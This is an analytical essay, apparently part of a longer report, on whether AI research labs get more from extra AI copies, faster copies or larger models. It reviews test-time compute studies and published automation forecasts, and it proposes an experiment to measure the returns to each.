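Studies of how models answer questions often call inference compute "test-time compute". The usual ways to increase it correspond roughly to the three uses of a research budget. Sampling many answers in parallel is like running more copies. Reasoning for longer is like running a faster copy, since a copy that runs twice as fast can write twice as much reasoning by the same deadline. The third is to use a larger model.

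Much of the early work dates from 2024. In Emadi's account, Brown and colleagues showed that the chance of getting at least one correct answer keeps rising as a model makes more attempts, even when the system can't reliably pick the correct one. Snell and colleagues found that whether searching among answers works better than revising them depends on how hard the question is. Wu and colleagues found that, with the same amount of computation, small models using a good search method could beat larger ones on mathematics problems. Chen and colleagues showed that choosing the most common of a model's answers can become less accurate as the number of answers grows, because on some questions the most common answer is wrong.

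These results came before most models were trained to reason at length, so the numbers are out of date. Emadi notes that training changes which methods work. A model trained to use a long chain of reasoning gains more from one than a model that is only prompted to continue.

Repeated sampling shows why a single value of λ can't describe every task. If each attempt is independently correct with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts is correct is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p is 0.2, the local exponent on n falls from 0.89 at the first attempt to 0.27 at the tenth. When p is 0.01, it is still 0.95 at the tenth. As long as someone can recognize a correct answer, extra copies therefore remain almost fully productive on a hard problem but soon add little on an easy one.

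Meeting that condition often takes a lot of compute. In an example from Emadi, the budget is 12 units of compute, and each attempt uses one unit and has a 0.2 probability of being correct. One method of choosing among the attempts uses 0.1 units per attempt and finds a correct answer 65% of the time when there is one. A better method uses 0.8 units per attempt and succeeds 95% of the time. With the first method, the developer can make ten attempts and returns a correct answer 58% of the time. With the better method, it can make only six attempts but returns a correct answer 70% of the time. Research is similar if checking an idea takes more compute than coming up with it.

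Emadi finds three recurring problems with using such studies to decide how to spend a budget. Many studies count a question as solved if any attempt is correct, even if the system couldn't have told which one was correct. Some let the system use information it wouldn't have in practice, such as the answer key. And some leave out costs, such as the cost of training the model that checks the answers.

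The Meta study avoids the first problem because it scores the solution each team selected. The second partly applies, since a lab rarely has a clean hidden score for its research, and the third applies because the study's budget excludes inference compute. TasteVal also excludes thinking from its compute limit, but it reports the total cost of each run, so readers can at least see what the extra thinking cost.

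There is less evidence about teams than about repeated attempts. According to Emadi's summary, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried many ways of coordinating agents and found that adding agents can help or hurt, depending on the task and on how the agents work together. They recorded detailed costs for only some of the setups. Roberts and colleagues (2026) consider model size, training data and the number of attempts together. They find that a developer can do better by training a model on more data than usual for its size and using it for many attempts. But they again measure whether any attempt succeeds, so the result probably overstates how useful small models are to a lab that has to find the right answer among the attempts.

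### More tokens help only if the agent can use them

Even for a single agent, the benefit of working longer depends on how the agent organizes its work. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *The Organization of Inference*, gave agents 40 software problems and a limit of either 12,000 or 24,000 tokens, counting each new piece of text once. Two models attempted each problem three times under each condition.

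Some agents started work immediately, while others first had to study the code and write a plan without seeing the problem they would have to fix. This deliberately artificial setup measures what happens when the planning part of a system lacks the information it needs.

| Way of working | Solved with 12,000 tokens | Solved with 24,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Start immediately | 59.6% | 59.6% |
| Plan first, problem hidden | 36.2% | 51.2% |

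The exponent on tokens depended on whether the agents planned first. It was zero for agents that started immediately and 0.5 for those that planned. The agents that started immediately usually finished well below the lower token limit, so raising it made no difference to them. Nearly half of the planning runs hit the lower limit, and fewer than 1% hit the higher one.

In a separate set of runs, the planner could see the problem. With 12,000 tokens, the planning agents solved 45.6%, compared with 55.4% for agents that started immediately. In 67 of the 240 planning runs, the agent never began working on a fix. With 24,000 tokens, the planning agents solved 82.5% and the agents that started immediately solved 52.9%. Zhang and colleagues treat the 24,000-token comparison only as supporting evidence, because one result was missing and this part of the study therefore failed a completeness requirement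 they had set in advance.

The choice of problems probably favored the agents that started immediately. Zhang and colleagues ran such agents on a larger pool of problems with the 12,000-token limit and kept only the problems that the agents solved at least once in three tries. The measured penalty for planning at that limit may therefore be too large. The reversal at 24,000 tokens is harder to explain this way, because the selection worked against the planners there too.

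A low measured return to speed could therefore mean that serial thinking has little value, or only that the agent stops before using all its time. Likewise, a low return to more copies could mean that extra copies have little value, or only that they work together poorly. Meta's eight agents reached 65.2 or 76.0 depending on whether they could build on earlier solutions. An exponent measured on agents that use their time or copies poorly is a lower limit on what a developer could get.

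### An experiment that would measure all three exponents

No study described here varies the number of copies, their speed and model size on the same tasks. Trammell's proposed test, with increasingly large groups of agents, would measure λ but not the effects of faster agents or larger models. To choose between the three uses of compute, a developer needs to estimate λ, φ and γ in one experiment, with research output measured the same way throughout.

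A natural measure is the time a team takes to reach a fixed score on an open-ended research task. If research output doubles, the team takes half as long. Emadi notes that rescaling the score can reverse conclusions about how two resources interact. Measuring time avoids this problem because rescaling doesn't change how long a team needs to reach a given result.

The experiment would start from a small team and increase one input at a time. The times below are invented and are based on a reference team that needs 100 hours.

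| Change to the team | Hours to reach the target | Exponent | Compute used per hour | Return on compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times the copies | 50 | λ = 0.50 | 4 times | 0.50 |
| 4 times the speed | 40 | φ = 0.66 | 8 times | 0.44 |
| A model 4 times as large | 35 | γ = 0.76 | 5 times | 0.65 |

Each exponent is the logarithm of the speedup divided by the logarithm of 4. The last column divides by the logarithm of the increase in compute instead, so it accounts for the extra chip time that fast copies and large models need. In this example, speed has a higher exponent than copies but a lower return, and the larger model is the best use of the budget.

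The experimenters would have to give every team the same total experiment compute, as a fixed pool of chips that members of larger teams would have to queue for. If each new copy brought its own GPU, as in the Meta study, λ would include the value of the added GPU. Repeating the experiment with a larger pool would show how far a shortage of experiments lowers each exponent.

Experiments on model size should compare models from one family, with the same training method and different numbers of parameters. Comparing an old model with a new one would mix the effect of size with that of better algorithms.

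The experimenters can easily slow a copy down, but chips limit how much they can speed it up. They could imitate a faster copy by slowing down everything else. To test a copy at ten times the normal speed on a 24-hour project with two-hour experiments, they would let a normal copy work for 240 hours and hold back each result until 20 hours after the experiment started. The normal copy could then do as much thinking per experiment as the fast one would. The experimenters could use this method to measure φ at speeds no current hardware can reach, but they would still need real chips to measure κ.

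Changing one input at a time measures the exponents only near the starting point, so some teams should have two inputs changed at once. If the exponents are constant, a team with four times as many copies running at four times the speed would reach the target in 20 hours. If it took 30 hours, the combined gain would be smaller than the separate gains predict, and exponents measured separately would be a poor guide to a large budget.

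The experiment would need more tasks than any of these studies used. If we treat the standard errors in the Meta study as independent, the average exponent on the number of agents, between one and eight, is uncertain by about ±0.11, which is too much to distinguish a λ of 0.6 from one of 0.75. Reducing the uncertainty to ±0.05 would take about five times as many tasks, or around 150, though comparing teams task by task should lower that number. Each team should also have a good way to share results and should use its full time, and some tasks should have no automatic score.

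Finally, the experimenters would use the estimated exponents to predict the best division of a fixed inference budget. They would then compare a team that uses this division with teams that put the whole budget into copies, speed or size alone, on tasks they had not used for the estimates.

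## The splits that forecasters assume

No experiment has yet measured all three exponents, so forecasters have to assume how many AI researchers there will be, how fast they will think and how good they will be. Several have published their numbers, usually to estimate how quickly AI could improve once it automates research. A developer should know where these numbers come from before copying them.

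### Six tenfold steps

Greenblatt's essay for Redwood Research describes the first year after AI fully automates research at an AI company. His median guess is that better algorithms would raise effective compute a million-fold in that year, which is six tenfold steps. He supposes that each step brings three times as many copies, 1.25 times the speed and about 1.2 standard deviations of ability. (The last figure rests mainly on the exam and contest scores described earlier.)

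He starts with 20,000 copies running at 50 times human speed, each slightly less capable than the best human AI researcher. The table shows the steps with unrounded factors.

| Tenfold steps | Copies | Speed (human = 1) | Total thinking, in human researchers | Ability relative to the best human, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20,000 | 50 | 1 million | −0.5 |
| 1 | 60,000 | 63 | 3.8 million | 0.7 |
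| 2 | 180,000 | 78 | 14 million | 1.9 |
| 3 | 540,000 | 98 | 53 million | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1.6 million | 122 | 198 million | 4.3 |
| 5 | 4.9 million | 153 | 742 million | 5.5 |
| 6 | 14.6 million | 191 | 2.8 billion | 6.7 |

Greenblatt rounds the last row to 20 million copies that run at 200 times human speed and are about six standard deviations above the human range. The rounding raises the total amount of thinking to that of 4 billion human researchers, which matters little given how rough the other numbers are.

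Most of the starting speed of 50 comes from sources other than faster token generation. Greenblatt gets a factor of 3 from working all hours without tiring, 5 from thinking faster, 2 from better coordination, and 2 from varying how much compute a copy uses and handing some of its work to a faster model that uses less compute. These multiply to 60, which he rounds down to 50, partly for a neat number and partly because he worries he has overestimated the speedup.

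For a developer choosing between copies and speed, only the factor of 5 is clearly serial speed. Every copy can work all night however the developer divides the budget. Better coordination makes a group more productive, so it belongs with λ, and handing work to a smaller model changes m. Someone who treated the 50 as s would therefore overestimate how much faster the chips have to run.

Greenblatt doesn't put all the gains into intelligence because some work benefits more from additional AI researchers than from smarter ones, training runs have to be short, and companies will run many weaker models anyway. He also wanted a single trade-off for simplicity, although a company could reach many others by training several models. He speculates that his split is on the frontier of what is possible, but offers it as an aid to intuition "even if this tradeoff is suboptimal".

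We can test the split against the exponents. With κ = 1.5, the extra copies and speed in each step use about 4.2 times the compute. The table shows how much six steps raise research output if φ = 1 and we ignore ability.

| Use of the same compute | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's split | 103 | 535 |
| All copies | 74 | 633 |
| All speed | 309 | 309 |

If λ is 0.75, the split produces only 15% less research than the best choice. If λ is 0.5, it produces a third as much as putting everything into speed. But putting everything into speed would mean running each copy 309 times as fast as at the start, which is far beyond what current chips can do.

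A better argument for the split is that smaller models have a higher top speed. Suppose that better algorithms let a model 3.75 times smaller do the same research, so that the same budget provides 3.75 times as much thinking, as in each of Greenblatt's steps. If λ and φ stay the same, the developer should keep running its copies at the same fraction of their top speed. In Erdil's full hardware model, the difference between Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 405B suggests that top speed rises with about the fourth root of the reduction in size. The developer should then run 2.7 times as many copies at 1.4 times the speed, which is close to Greenblatt's 3 and 1.25. The agreement may be luck, because the fourth-root estimate comes from comparing just two models on one chip.

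The gain in ability is harder to justify. Villalobos and Atkinson's figures for training a small model to match a larger one imply that a tenfold gain would cut inference compute by a factor of about 3.8. The extra copies and speed in one of Greenblatt's steps would use all of that saving, yet his split also adds 1.2 standard deviations of ability. He could be right if new algorithms also reduce the compute needed to run a model of a given size, but otherwise the split seems to count part of the same gain twice.

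### Thirty copies at thirty times human speed

Davidson and Houlden start their forecast when an AI company can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. They choose these numbers "for concreteness" to define a milestone and don't derive them from a compute budget.

Speed contributes more of the gain than the number of copies, even though both factors are 30. If φ = 1, the 30 fast copies produce 30^λ × 30 times as much research as one person, before allowing for scarce experiments. If κ = 1, the same compute could run 900 copies at human speed, which would produce 900^λ times as much as one person. If κ = 1.5, the fast copies use as much compute as about 4,930 copies at human speed.

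| Copies and speed | Same compute as 30 by 30 if | Output, λ = 0.5 | Output, λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 copies at 30 times human speed | – | 164 | 385 |
| 900 copies at human speed | κ = 1 | 30 | 164 |
| 1 copy at 900 times human speed | κ = 1 | 900 | 900 |
| 4,930 copies at human speed | κ = 1.5 | 70 | 588 |
| 1 copy at 290 times human speed | κ = 1.5 | 290 | 290 |

The 30-by-30 mixture is never the best choice in this table, as expected with constant exponents. If κ = 1, it still produces more than five times as much as the 900 slow copies at λ = 0.5 and more than twice as much at λ = 0.75. If κ = 1.5 and λ = 0.75, the slow copies produce about 50% more than the mixture.

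Davidson and Houlden assume in their simulations that this workforce would initially speed up software progress by a factor of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. They base the range on surveys of AI researchers, a list of specific things the AI systems could do, and a simple Cobb-Douglas calculation. Their calculation with a separate exponent for speed gives about 15, as described earlier. Applying λ to both speed and the number of copies gives 7.7, which is much closer to their median. Their central forecast therefore gives speed little or no advantage over extra copies, although they didn't choose the median for that reason.

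The paper also borrows Greenblatt's split. For a company with 1,000 researchers, it starts with 30,000 AI systems running at 30 times human speed. After a million-fold gain in effective compute, Davidson and Houlden suggest that this workforce could grow to 30 million systems at 120 times human speed. They take the 1,000-fold increase in copies and the fourfold increase in speed from Greenblatt, so their figures aren't independent support for his. They also use his estimates of ability to compare their forecast with AI 2027's, so his illustration affects how fast other people's forecasts look.

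### SlowCorp, NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp

To assess the value of faster researchers, Greenblatt and Lifland ask what would happen if researchers were slower. They imagine three companies that use the same total compute over very different lengths of time. The last row of the table shows the number of chips per researcher.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
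| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Median at a leading AI company | Like a leading AI company after rapid hiring | Like the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute, in H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |
| H100s per researcher | 625,000 | 2,500 | 1 |

AutomatedCorp represents a lab whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so they experience 50 years of work in one calendar year. Greenblatt expects that NormalCorp, which has a year to work, would need at most a tenth of that time to match what SlowCorp achieves in its one week. By symmetry, AutomatedCorp should make progress at least about ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and his best guess is about 20 times.

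Staff grows fiftyfold in the step up but shrinks only fivefold in the step down, to allow for researchers getting in one another's way. Greenblatt describes this as roughly equivalent to a parallelization exponent of 0.7 between 800 and 4,000 people and 0.3 between 4,000 and 200,000. With those exponents, each change in staff counts as a factor of about 3. Speed changes by a factor of 50 in both steps, so it accounts for most of the difference between the companies if φ is near 1.

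Greenblatt's guesses also imply how much progress depends on labor. With φ = 1, SlowCorp has about 1/155 of NormalCorp's effective research labor, and AutomatedCorp has about 160 times NormalCorp's. If progress is 10 times slower at SlowCorp and 20 times faster at AutomatedCorp, its elasticity with respect to labor is about 0.46 between SlowCorp and NormalCorp and 0.59 between NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp. These values are fairly close to Davidson and Houlden's assumption that labor and experiments matter equally, though both would be lower if we also counted the changes in quality.

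One commenter on the essay expected a speedup of 10 times rather than 20, because a thousand AI groups working in parallel might find the same 20 insights 50 times. Trammell gives the economic reason this would be a waste, which is that a second copy of a discovery, unlike a second copy of a factory's product, is worth almost nothing. Greenblatt replied that the AI researchers are also faster and more capable. Even at his pessimistic exponent of 0.4, having 50 times as many workers is worth about a fivefold increase in speed (50^0.4 is 4.8), and these workers also think 50 times as fast.

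### Is slowing down a fair test of speeding up?

The argument works only if today's labs are in no special position between the slower company and the faster one. Greenblatt and Lifland consider a farm with a balanced supply of land and water. Taking away most of its water would ruin the harvest, but adding 100 times as much water wouldn't help much. If AI companies have balanced labor against compute in the same way, losing labor could hurt much more than gaining it would help.

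They doubt that this makes much difference, because compute for AI research has grown by more than seven orders of magnitude since the image-recognition model AlexNet in 2012, without either input becoming useless. Companies also can't buy much faster people at any price, so they have never had the chance to weigh speed against its cost. The essay asks readers to imagine aliens who think 50 times as slowly as we do. NormalCorp would look like AutomatedCorp to these aliens, who could use the same argument to predict that faster researchers would hardly help.

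A commenter objected that labs have adapted to their present ratio of labor to compute. SlowCorp's 800 employees would suddenly have 625,000 chips each and couldn't finish a normal training run, which takes longer than a week. If labs had always had such short deadlines and so many chips, they would have developed faster training runs and automated much more of their testing. SlowCorp would then still be slower than NormalCorp, but by much less than our intuition suggests. Compute has grown by seven orders of magnitude, but labs had years to adjust.

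This is a good objection to the tenfold estimate for SlowCorp. Part of the imagined slowdown comes from disruption, and removing the disruption doesn't produce a matching gain for AutomatedCorp. AutomatedCorp is further from today's ratio, with 2,500 times fewer chips per researcher than NormalCorp, but the commenter conceded that it would have plenty of researcher time to adapt. The forecasters behind the AI Futures Model, described below, similarly expect a lab with abundant AI labor to choose research that needs less compute.

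In another version of the objection, the scarce input is experiments near the size of the largest models, because the number of such experiments has not grown in the same way. Researchers may learn little from small models about methods that work only at large scale. A reply in the discussion suggests that AutomatedCorp could improve smaller models instead. These would use perhaps a thousandth of the training compute, a loss equivalent to a little over four years of algorithmic progress. That would be a reasonable trade if research at the smaller scale were 100 times as fast.

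The companies also differ in how long a computation can run. If the scenario is taken literally, AutomatedCorp could spend five of its 50 years on one training run using 50,000 chips. A real lab with fast AI researchers would have to finish the same run in a tenth of a calendar year, using 2.5 million chips, and some runs can't be split across that many chips. Greenblatt and Lifland ask readers to ignore this advantage. In a cleaner version, each company has 10 million chips, but SlowCorp's run at 50 times normal speed and AutomatedCorp's run at one-fiftieth of normal speed.

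A commenter replied that SlowCorp would also need networks, data collection and deliveries that were 50 times as fast, and that all of this was hard to ignore. The response was that most of these things matter little for AI progress over a year. That may be true of deliveries, but not of experiments. In the cleaner version, every experiment takes AutomatedCorp's researchers 50 times as long in their own time. In the earlier example with 40 hours of thinking and a four-hour experiment, thinking 50 times as fast shortens the cycle from 44 hours to 4.8, so the copy finishes only about nine times as many cycles.

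One commenter described an AI workforce as more people with more time to think between experiments, and tentatively expected the returns to that extra thinking to fall quite steeply. If so, the value of speed depends more on how good the extra planning is than on whether AIs fit 50 years of thought into one year.

### Forecasting models without a separate speed

The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a forecast from the group behind AI 2027, divides research skill into coding and research taste. Coding determines how fast a lab can carry out its experiments. Taste is the ability to choose directions, pick the right experiments and learn from the results.

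The model has three stages. In the first, AI takes over all the coding. In the second, it matches the research taste of the best human researcher, and in the third it exceeds it. As coding labor becomes plentiful, experiment compute limits the lab's progress and further gains in coding matter less and less. Better taste remains valuable because it gets more out of each experiment. In some of the fastest simulations, improvements in taste alone are enough for each doubling of AI capabilities to take less time than the last.

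Extra coding labor has diminishing returns even before experiments become scarce. In the model, coding speed grows with roughly the square root of parallel labor (λ = 0.5), so four times as much labor makes coding about twice as fast. Taste grows exponentially with standard deviations of ability, and an increase of three standard deviations multiplies the value of research by about 3.7. A lab would need about 14 times the coding labor to get the same factor from coding, and scarce experiments would reduce the gain.

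This supports ability over numbers much more strongly than Greenblatt's split does. But better training could improve taste without making the AI model larger. The results also depend on the structure of the forecasting model. The group's forecast for fully automated coding is three to five years later than in its previous model, more because of changes in modeling than new evidence. Most of the shift came from how the forecasting model treats the automation of AI research.

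Cunningham and colleagues define effective AI labor as the inference compute used for research multiplied by a power of the AI's capability. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Each extra point on the index increases effective labor as much as 16% to 35% more inference compute would.

The formula has no term for serial speed. If κ is above 1, it counts the extra compute that fast copies need as extra labor. Leaving out speed is a reasonable simplification in a paper about whether AI progress can sustain its own acceleration, but no one can use the formula to choose between more copies and faster ones.

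The paper does cover quality. In its calibration, ten times the training compute raises the index by about 15 points, equivalent to using 10 to 90 times the inference compute. This range comes from Villalobos and Atkinson's estimates for ordinary language tasks and already accounts for the extra compute needed to run the larger model. With λ = 0.5, the lower end would triple research output on a fixed inference budget, compared with the factor of 2.2 from Davidson's assumption. Both estimates favor the largest available model, but the 10-to-90 range comes from dividing the results of two studies that used different tasks and generations of models.

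The value of better AI also depends on how much of the research budget goes to inference. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each index point raised research effort by about 15%. In their formula, inference must make up about half of all research spending to reach that threshold, even at the highest value for quality. At the lowest value, no share is quite enough. They don't know the current share, but OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months.

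Whitfill and Cunningham, two of the nine economists who wrote the paper, call its calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They say the link between better models and faster algorithmic progress is the most uncertain.

### What researchers report, and what to ask them

Existing surveys mostly measure how much AI helps. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported productivity gains of 1.4 to 2 times. They also cite Anthropic's report of a gain of about 4 times among its staff with the model Claude Mythos Preview, but consider that figure very likely an overestimate. They calculate that even if the Anthropic figure is accurate, research productivity has risen by only about 9% for each point on the capabilities index since early 2025.

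The AI Futures Project now uses estimates of AI's effect on researchers as one way to set the effective compute needed to automate coding. But a person who works twice as fast with AI might have several copies working in parallel, or one good assistant that answers quickly. The overall gain doesn't distinguish between these cases, which have different implications for a compute budget.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest surveying research managers on how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. The answers would help to show whether a shortage of compute limits the value of more researchers. The survey would be useful for dividing inference compute if managers also estimated how much more progress the same researchers would make by thinking and working twice as fast, with experiments taking as long as before.

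Suppose managers said that twice the researchers would mean 30% more progress and twice the speed 50% more. The exponents would be 0.38 and 0.58, so speed would be the better use of compute if κ was below about 1.5. A shortage of experiment compute would reduce both exponents but have less effect on their ratio, which is what the developer needs. People may be poor judges of a speed they have never experienced, so the managers' answers would be weaker evidence than an experiment with agents, though much cheaper to collect.

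A lab's own choices could provide similar evidence. Cunningham and colleagues point out that spending shares reflect what a company believes about its inputs, even if those beliefs are wrong. Similarly, if a lab can run its AI researchers at any speed and chooses one where κ is 2, it is acting as if φ is twice λ.

### Could any of these splits be the best one?

None of the published splits comes from solving the budget problem, but they could still be close to the best solution. The simplest test is to double the speed, cut the number of copies to stay within the budget, and see whether research output rises.

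Greenblatt and Lifland assume that a copy at 50 times human speed needs about ten H100s and one at human speed needs a fifth of an H100. Compute per copy is then exactly proportional to speed (κ = 1), though they note that this ignores the compute saved by running slowly. At that rate, AutomatedCorp could run 100,000 researchers at 100 times human speed instead of 200,000 at 50 times. With φ = 1 and their exponent of 0.3 for large teams, the faster team would provide 62% more effective research labor.

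Davidson and Houlden's mixture fails the same test. With their λ of 0.6, and φ and κ both equal to 1, 15 copies at 60 times human speed provide 32% more effective labor than 30 copies at 30 times human speed.

Either split could be right if speed takes more compute. AutomatedCorp's would be best if κ were about 3.3 at its chosen speed, and Davidson and Houlden's if κ were about 1.7. Chips have such values on the steeper part of their curves. On the GB200, for example, κ reaches 3.3 at around 113 tokens a second. But none of these forecasters says how many tokens a second correspond to human speed, so we can't tell where 30 or 50 times human speed falls on the curve.

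An imperfect split makes little difference to a forecast. If progress rises with the square root of effective labor, the 62% improvement for AutomatedCorp would add about 27% to the pace of progress. That is small compared with Davidson and Houlden's range of 2 to 32 for the initial speedup. The split would matter more to a developer, because it could get that 27% without buying more chips.
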